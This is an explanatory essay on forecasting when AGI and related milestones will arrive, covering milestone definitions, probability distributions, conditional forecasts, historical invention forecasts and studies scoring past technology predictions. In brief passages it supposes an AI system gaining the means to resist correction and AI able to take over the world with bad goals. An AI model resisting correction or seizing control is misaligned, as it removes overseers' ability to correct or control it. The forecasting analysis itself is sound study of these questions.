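# Forecasting when extremely powerful AI will arrive, and planning without a date

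## What is being forecast, and how a date is stated

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Company executives, academics, economists and amateur forecasters all publish timelines, and governments have begun to take an interest. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the question of when AGI will arrive has moved from speculation into strategy and policy.

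Published forecasts differ widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave even odds that AI would fully automate remote work by 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the two forecasts as examples of short and long timelines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Amodei and Erdil disagree about the pace of AI, but they are also dating different events. A system could be smarter than almost everyone some years before it could take over every remote job.

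### The milestones

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. They expected the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has issued regular forecasts since then. It has mostly stopped using the term AGI because people define it so differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead sets out narrower milestones, each with a test.

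The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI passes this test if, with 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, it could do the coding as fast as the company's human coders could without AI.

AI research involves writing code, but also choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project calls skill at these other tasks research taste, and a Superhuman AI Researcher has as much of it as the best human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Forecasters watch for this milestone because such AI could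 build its own successors, and later milestones might then follow quickly.

AGI has many competing definitions. Sarma and colleagues collect several of them:

- OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level.
- Some surveys of experts ask about machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.
- One group of researchers scores AI on ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory, against a well-educated adult. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%.
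- The AI Futures Project uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A top expert is a much higher bar than a typical worker. To count as TED-AI, a system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. By a looser standard, AGI may already be here. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems should count, and Ord, who would set the bar somewhat higher, accepts that the matter is debatable. The concept of AGI is most useful from a distance, and Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers on the ground can sensibly plan to rope themselves together for the climb through the cloud, but once they are in the mist they cannot tell exactly when they entered it.

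Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a lead in ability over the best human that is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, not by test scores. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Modellers often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before TED-AI, if less capable systems were enough to remake the economy, or decades after it.

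These differences can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116, although the two sound nearly alike. Kokotajlo's dates in December 2025 were a year apart, with even odds of an Automated Coder by 2030 and of a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2031.

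Labels can change meaning from one forecast to the next. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from April 2025, a superhuman AI researcher had to do the job of the best human researcher but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The 2026 wording drops the explicit conditions on speed and cost. The "superhuman coder" of 2025 was also a higher bar than today's Automated Coder. It had to match a company with 30 copies of every programmer, each as good as the best one and working 30 times faster. Someone who compares a 2025 forecast with a 2026 forecast without checking the definitions may think the forecasters changed their minds when it was the definition that changed.

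If reaching milestone B requires reaching milestone A, a consistent forecaster must think A at least as likely as B by any given year. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance by 2030 must give at least a 40% chance, by the same year, to every milestone that superintelligence requires.

### Existence, use and irreversibility

Even when forecasters agree on the milestone, they can mean different things by its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast existence and economists tend to forecast effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 could both be right.

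The gaps between these stages have sometimes been long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. Those gaps are a poor guide to how long AI will take, because software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

A forecast can also concern when the effects of AI become irreversible. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the development of a capable system from its impact on the physical world, and both from a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. If an AI system inside one company gained the means to resist correction, that point might pass before most people had used the system. Mowshowitz expects the loss of control, if it comes, to be gradual, but still finds it useful to speak of a point,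 much as Ord does with the cloud.

Careful forecasters can blur this distinction too. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists Kokotajlo's past dates for AGI. The entry for November 2020 is 2030, but it is based on a statement that there was a 50% chance of the point of no return coming by 2030. The entry for November 2023 is based on another event, AI becoming able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The series is still informative, but a jump of a year or two could come from the wording alone.

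The stage that matters depends on the decision. A laboratory worried about theft or misuse has to act when the ability exists, while a ministry planning for unemployment can watch the labour market and will usually have more warning.

### Dates as probabilities

Nobody has enough evidence to name the year, so a forecast is best given as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each year and the remainder to "much later" or "never". The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which arrival has a 50% probability. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, so there is a one in five chance that the true date lies outside it.

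The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a particular year if it has not happened before. Suppose it is a constant 10%. The chance that the event has still not happened after *n* years is then 0.9 to the power *n*, which falls to one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years. The most likely single year is the next one, with a chance of 10%. The year after has a 9% chance, because the event must first fail to happen next year (0.9 × 0.1), and the chance keeps shrinking each year after that. The 80% interval runs from about one year to about 22. Someone with this forecast could answer "next year", "in six or seven years" or "some time in the next two decades", depending on how the question was put.

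Most AI timelines are lopsided in a similar way. The event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side and the median falls after the mode.

Ord reports Kokotajlo's probability distribution, from early 2026, for when TED-AI will arrive. The mode was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A newspaper could truthfully have reported that 2028 was the most likely year, that TED-AI would probably not arrive by 2028, that it had an even chance of arriving by 2030, or that it might not arrive until after 2050.

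Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term. The last column below gives the hazard rate for a whole term, calculated from Ord's figures.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance if it has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | |

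The hazard is a little over 10% per year in the current term, about 15% in the next and about 10% in the one after. The later fall is reasonable because, if the early 2030s passed without TED-AI, that would suggest that the problem was harder than it had looked, or that the money and computing power behind recent progress had stopped growing.

A forecast stated as a single year leaves all of this out. Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" take it to mean roughly three to five, and that a policymaker would come closer to Kokotajlo's meaning with "no idea when it will happen". Ord admits that this phrase understates how informative Kokotajlo's distribution is, since the distribution put nearly two thirds of the probability before 2033. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The argument for a distribution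 this wide is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range must assume that nearly all the others are wrong.

Confusing the mode of a forecast with its median has already produced misleading news. When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was its authors' mode, and their medians were somewhat later; Kokotajlo's was 2028. In January 2026 several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, reported that Kokotajlo had pushed the date back. According to the AI Futures Project, the articles compared the old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings. Those settings came from Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, who expected AGI later. Kokotajlo's own median did move later, from 2028 to December 2030.

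An author's forecast can also differ from their model's output, because authors adjust for what they think the model leaves out. In that same month, Lifland's own median for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution is now out of date. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, and a larger revision followed in November.

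### Conditional forecasts

Many timelines are conditional forecasts, which cover only futures that meet a stated assumption. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave chances of between 35% and 65%, depending on the author, that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast excludes futures in which companies or governments substantially slow development on purpose, whereas an unconditional forecast would include them.

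In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supplementary notes had implied that their forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the group had been assuming there would be none. They decided to forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which they thought more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

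Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires also forecasting how likely the condition is. As an invented example, suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that the chance of a slowdown is 20%. The unconditional chance is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by law, would delay TED-AI by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, December 2026). Oscar added the panel's full range of possible delays to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, which made the median dates seven to nine months later. The calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far. Oscar doubts this because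 a longer wait gives governments more time to pass laws, although a short and alarming one could make them keener to act.

Other conditions are easier to miss. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical improvement will continue, and note that a financial squeeze or a technical plateau would change the outlook. A date stated without such assumptions can look like a prediction of what will happen when its author meant only to say how fast the technology could advance.

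In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. As of December 2026, the Superhuman AI Researcher is still a forecast. Lifland and colleagues think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, while Mowshowitz puts the chance slightly below one half.

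## Why the date of an invention is hard to predict

Forecasters who agree on a milestone and on the conditions still give dates for AI that are years or decades apart. Inventors have also struggled to predict when their own work would succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was a lifetime away, but he flew in 1903. Such errors have several explanations, some of which prove much less than they seem to.

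### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The most general argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief, which he found in Marxism among other places, that history follows laws that scholars can use to predict the future. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

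A critique on Mises Wire, a website of economic and political commentary, identifies the second premise as the key step. Popper supported it with the logical point that if we could foresee today what we will only discover tomorrow, we would already know it. Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, illustrated this with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicts its invention has to explain what a wheel is, and by doing so invents it.

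This rules out predicting the contents of a discovery but not its date, because a forecaster can describe what an invention will do without saying how it will work. H. G. Wells did this in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which scientists learn to release atomic energy and governments build atomic bombs. Wells did not know how either would work, and the date he gave for the key discovery, 1933, was close only by luck.

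Popper's argument undermines the most natural way to predict when a project will finish, which is to list the remaining steps, estimate how long each will take and add up the estimates. A step that depends on undiscovered knowledge cannot go on the list. The argument does not rule out other methods, such as statistical ones, at least in principle. Physicists can predict how long half the atoms in a radioactive sample will take to decay without knowing which will decay next. But inventions are much less alike than atoms, so a statistical method may work badly for them.

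### Work missing from the list

In 1899 Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, a power source and a means of control. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, he thought earlier researchers had already collected enough data to design the wings, and he expected car makers to develop a light enough engine, which left control as the remaining problem.

The Wright brothers calculated that their 1900 glider would carry a pilot in a wind of about 21 miles per hour with its wings tilted at three degrees, but it needed more than 25 miles per hour and a tilt of almost 20 degrees. Their much larger 1901 glider also produced less lift than they had calculated. The shortfall came partly from a standard figure for air pressure that engineers had used without question for nearly 150 years. When Wilbur tried to turn the 1901 glider, it swung back in the opposite direction,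 an effect now known as adverse yaw. After two seasons of work, the brothers had a longer list of problems than when they started.

Wilbur's prediction on the way home survives in several versions. In his own account, reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he said that men would fly some day but not "within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech in Paris, quoted by Great Aviation Quotes, he said he had told Orville it would take 50 years. He was 34 when he made the prediction, so these two versions mean roughly the same thing. Orville remembered "a thousand years". These are all recollections of a discouraged man's private remark, so they are poor evidence about the forecasts that experts make in public, but they do show how the problem looked to someone two years from solving it. Back in Dayton, the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many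 wing shapes themselves. They flew on 17 December 1903.

Nuclear energy was hard to predict because a fact of nature was still unknown. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting of the British Association that hopes of getting power from splitting atoms were "moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a physics blog post, defends the remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired charged particles at atoms. The nucleus repels such particles, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts direct hits at about one in a million tries, so the method used far more energy than it released. In some reports of the speech, Rutherford also limited his claim to the means and knowledge then available. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford took the possibility more seriously in private.

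The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he was crossing a London street when he thought of a way round the difficulty. Neutrons have no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, creating a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke.

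Toby Ord tells this story in *The Precipice* (2020) as a warning against trusting experts. The historian Alex Wellerstein is more cautious, noting on the blog Restricted Data that the exact date is disputed and that Szilard's secret 1934 patent describes a device that would not have worked. Szilard knew of no element that behaved in the required way, and much of the scheme relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks a physicist of the time could reasonably have dismissed it.

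Szilard, the most committed believer in the chain reaction, eventually gave up too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted the results that led physicists to realise that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January and reinstated the patent. Estimating the remaining work more carefully would not have helped him predict the date, because the date depended on a property of uranium that nobody knew about.

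### Thresholds

Some inventions produce almost nothing until every part works. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader hopped 185 feet in an unstable steam-powered machine, eight inches off the ground. Otto Lilienthal made controlled glides of more than 750 feet in the 1890s, but without an engine. In 1901 the Wrights broke the distance record for gliding but, in Wilbur's words, "considered our experiments a failure". The parts of the aeroplane improved for years before anyone built a successful one.

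A nuclear reactor has an exact threshold at *k* = 1, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Below the threshold, *N* starting neutrons lead to a total of *N* + *Nk* + *Nk*² + …, which equals *N* / (1 − *k*). The total is ten times the starting number at *k* = 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99, but in both cases the reaction dies out. Just above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. A reactor at 0.99 would have looked useless to a visitor, even though it was close to the threshold.

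Enrico Fermi, who led the work on the first reactor, could predict when it would start, unlike a visitor, because he could measure how close it was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. That required a neutron multiplication factor of 1, and his first large test pile, in 1941, gave about 0.87. As the team stacked the final reactor in Chicago late in 1942, they plotted their readings layer by layer and worked out in advance which layer would take the factor past 1. The reactor started on 2 December.

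### Money follows progress

A forecaster also has to guess how hard people will work on the problem. For most of the nineteenth century, engineers avoided flight because working on it hurt their reputations. Octave Chanute, introducing Wilbur Wright's September 1901 lecture (*Some Aeronautical Experiments*), said that those who did look into it soon concluded that engines were too heavy. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Engines had improved greatly since then, and serious people had begun to take an interest.

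Funding changed more abruptly in nuclear physics. Early in 1939 Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium for an experiment. That summer the US Navy told him it would be almost impossible for it to fund such research. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October, but according to the Nuclear Museum it had little money at first. By 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, employed more than 100,000 people. A forecaster in 1939 who estimated the work perfectly but assumed that budgets would stay the same would have predicted the bomb decades too late.

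When effort is rising fast, the date of an invention depends heavily on how long the rise continues. Suppose the remaining work would take *W* years at today's level of effort, and effort grows continuously at a rate *g*. The time needed is then *T* = ln(1 + *gW*) / *g*. If *W* is 100 years and effort doubles every five years, the work takes about 19 years. If there is actually twice as much work as the forecaster estimated, it takes about 24 years, only five more. But if effort stops growing after the first decade, the original amount of work takes about 30 years. The formula assumes that twice the effort gets twice as much done, which is optimistic for research, where some steps have to wait for others.

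A forecast can change how much effort people put into an invention. Szilard said that Rutherford's dismissal set him thinking about chain reactions. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Ord and others, treats this link as a reason to find Rutherford's error less surprising. A commenter on the reply drew the opposite conclusion, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery. The commenter has the better argument for anyone trying to name a date, because a forecast that provokes people into proving it wrong is harder to get right.

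### What insiders know, and what they tell

Even the people closest to the work can forecast badly, and Fermi is the usual example. In early 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium, and asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to pass this on to Fermi. According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility", which he put at ten per cent when Rabi asked what he meant. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

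Fermi ran the first reactor less than four years later, but a single case cannot show that his 10% estimate was bad, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. He had thought of the chain reaction independently, had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington, and was preparing an experiment to look for the neutrons. The problem was mostly communication, since few people who hear "remote possibility" would think of one chance in ten.

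Insiders may also keep what they know to themselves. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn confirmed that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and Szilard wanted to withhold the result. A French team published the same finding a fortnight later, and the physicists in New York decided to publish too. Research became secret later, during the war, and most of the world first learned of atomic weapons from the news about Hiroshima.

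Several years after the Wright brothers first flew, well-informed people were still arguing about whether anyone ever would. *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* (Kelly, 1955), by their authorised biographer, describes how they invited reporters to a field near Dayton in 1904, but the engine misfired and the reporters lost interest. Over the next two years the brothers flew beside a public road and a tram line, and in October 1905 Wilbur covered 24 miles in 38 minutes. Passengers asked a local newspaper why it had printed nothing. "We just didn't believe it," its city editor told Kelly. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* attributes the doubts, which lasted until Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908, to the brothers' own secrecy. Kelly had the brothers' reputation to defend, but it is hard to see how flights over an open field beside a tram line could have been secret, though the brothers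 were more guarded in the years that followed.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used these cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that no clear sign would show in advance that AGI was near. He was replying to researchers who had suggested waiting for such a sign before working on AGI safety.

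"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% did. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, all of them open to dispute, and none that would let people act on it together without fear of embarrassment.

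Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to solve a problem feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. He accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but objects that they would have said it even if the solution were two years away. Progress also depends on whoever knows the most, so an average researcher's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what the leading team can do. And researchers tend to judge the future by the tools they have now, though those tools can improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

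At a conference where prominent AI researchers were agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best programs then scored 50% to 60%. The second forecast was correct, but programs reached 90% in 2019, only months after the two years ended. The researchers could make a forecast when pressed, but they were far less sure about the next two years than they had sounded about the next few decades.

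The main objection is that the historical cases are hand-picked. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all use some of the same few examples. *Failures in technology forecasting* points out that someone looking for expert blunders could find four good ones whether experts were right 1% or 99% of the time. The cases prove that confident experts can be badly wrong, but not how often they are. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that hand-picked cases still count if the list they come from is short. If only 100 technologies have mattered as much as flight and nuclear weapons, two complete surprises mean the chance of another is at least 2%. That should worry anyone who was certain there would be warning, though it adds little for people who already had doubts.

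Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the fire alarm analogy. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence builds up and a few risk embarrassment by speaking first. Events since then fit this fairly well. By 2026, company executives and forecasting groups were openly giving dates only a few years away, though no single event had made it respectable to do so. But Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain arguable, since scholars now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

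### Reasons to think dates can be predicted

Two people often have the same invention at the same time, which would be rare if inventions depended mainly on flashes of genius. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once the knowledge and tools it needs are in place. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such cases. In about a fifth of them the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart.

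In 1939, two groups in New York and one in Paris showed, within weeks of each other, that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. The New York groups were not fully independent, since Fermi's group borrowed Szilard's neutron source, but the French team worked separately. Nobody could have predicted the date of this result in December 1938, but by the end of January any well-informed physicist could have said that the question would be settled within months.

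The historian Derek de Solla Price showed why simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence than it looks. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples on a tree. By chance, about 26% of the apples would have two or more men reaching for them, which looks like a lot of simultaneous discovery, but about 37% would have none. Similarly, all the prerequisites for an invention can exist before anyone finds it. With 3,000 men, only 5% of the apples would be left. Knowing the prerequisites therefore helps a forecaster estimate the earliest possible date more than the latest, unless a great many people are looking for the invention.

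Large engineering projects offer better evidence that people can name a date and keep to it. In May 1961, when the United States had sent one man into space for 15 minutes, President Kennedy committed the country to landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The physics was centuries old, and engineers could list most of what they had to build. Congress also adjusted the budget to suit the date, which is help that most forecasters lack, and NASA took more than 4% of federal spending at its peak. Apollo is a hand-picked case too. In 1971, American campaigners hoped to conquer cancer by 1976, but nobody understood the disease well enough to list the steps.

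### What makes a date more predictable

How well anyone can predict an invention's date depends most on whether the remaining work is engineering or discovery. Kennedy's engineers were mostly building things they knew were possible, whereas Szilard needed an element that might not have existed. A date is also easier to predict when someone can measure progress toward a known endpoint, as Fermi could, and when funding is committed in advance. Once an invention becomes feasible, competition between many capable teams makes a long delay less likely.

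Prediction is hardest when a single unknown fact could make the project possible or impossible, or when partial success looks the same as failure. Outsiders find it even harder if the leading team works in secret. These conditions can change quickly, so a forecast that was reasonable one year may be obsolete the next.

Some features of AI make the date of AGI easier to predict, and others make it harder. Forecasters can measure computing power and test scores, and several well-funded companies are competing. But nobody knows what score would amount to AGI or whether AGI requires a discovery that no one has made, and much of the best evidence is available only inside the companies.

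## How past technology forecasts turned out, and what base rates give

Scoring every item on a list of old forecasts is a fairer test than hand-picking blunders such as Wilbur Wright's, which cannot show how often forecasters go wrong. Few researchers have done this, and the success rates they report range from 14% to 89%, largely because they counted different things as success.

### Scoring old forecasts

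In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight technologists and futurists rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The top two ratings were "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and "Okay", for a good one that had. About 45% of the forecasts averaged "Okay" or better, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the highest rated, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were near the bottom.

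Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each item, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", or roughly a 17% to 83% chance. Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, infers that they gave everything on the main list a chance above 83%. If so, they were badly overconfident. In their defence, they wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

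About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computing had already been getting cheaper and more powerful for years by 1967, so Kahn and Wiener could extend the trend.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, set a harder test. Each forecast named a year and passed if the event happened within 30% of its time horizon, early or late. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010, for example, passed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did.

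Fye and colleagues looked at nine features of the forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the method clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while forecasts from experts were the most likely to come true eventually. The forecasts were too early as often as they were too late, so simply adding a few years won't correct a technology forecast.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favorable result. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from works written by five authors in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit for those that were half right. The average was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed towards a field where research had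 advanced and was still going on, but a forecast can meet that standard even if nobody has built the system it describes.

Forecasts about information technology again scored higher. Those about sensing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Forecasts about direct-fire weapons averaged only 0.50.

### Why the scores differ so much

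Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020 and ignored when it had arrived. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have laser-guided tank shells by 2020, and the first ones appeared in 1998. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as fully correct. Fye and colleagues would score it as wrong, because 1998 is much more than seven and a half years from 2020. Their stricter rule is more useful for judging how far to trust a date.

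Vague wording also raises scores. In 1964 forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a judge scoring this must decide how many services count as many, and whether a machine that is good only at IQ tests has a high IQ. A judge who knows what happened next can easily choose the reading that came true. Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest statements, which reduces the guesswork but means that their average covers only the clearer forecasts.

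Forecasters who grade their own predictions tend to be generous. The futurist Andy Hines, on his blog Andy Hinesight, puts the accuracy of his and his colleagues' forecasts at about 67%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his forecasts were exactly right and 3% were wrong. Hines says he found it sobering to reread Albright's paper, which used an independent panel.

A high score may also mean that the forecasts were easy, as in Muehlhauser's example of predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. The military list has a different problem, which is that its authors sometimes contradicted each other. It includes forecasts both that an electromagnetic gun will work on an aircraft and that no ground or air platform will have one, and it has similar contradictions about laser weapons. Two opposite forecasts will usually produce one success, regardless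 of how much the forecasters know.

Few studies offer a baseline for comparison. Kott and Perconti describe one that does. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. By 2011, they had been right about 13. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the result is respectable, though the sample is tiny.

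The forecasters' confidence also matters. A 45% success rate would be excellent if they had thought each event unlikely, but terrible if they had thought each nearly certain. Kott and Perconti removed phrases such as "it is possible" from the forecasts and scored them as plain assertions, so their average cannot show whether the forecasters were overconfident. They also did not count important technologies that all five forecasters failed to foresee. They regard this as the more serious gap, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon nobody predicted as from a prediction that failed.

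Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from these studies, and their percentages depend too much on the scoring to apply to an AI timeline. However, Albright, Fye and Kott used different lists and rules, and all found that forecasts about computing did better than others. That is some reason to take trends in computing seriously, but forecasts of human-level AI are also about computing, and their record is much worse.

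### The famous failures

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite a 1965 book for this prediction, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

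Simon expected people to keep working because it would be economical, but he still thought machines would be technically capable of the work by about 1980, which was wrong. The two views are compatible because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people can have it even against machines that are better at everything. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

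In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. This is another well-known failed forecast, but he may never have made it. He denied the quote, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Still, Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

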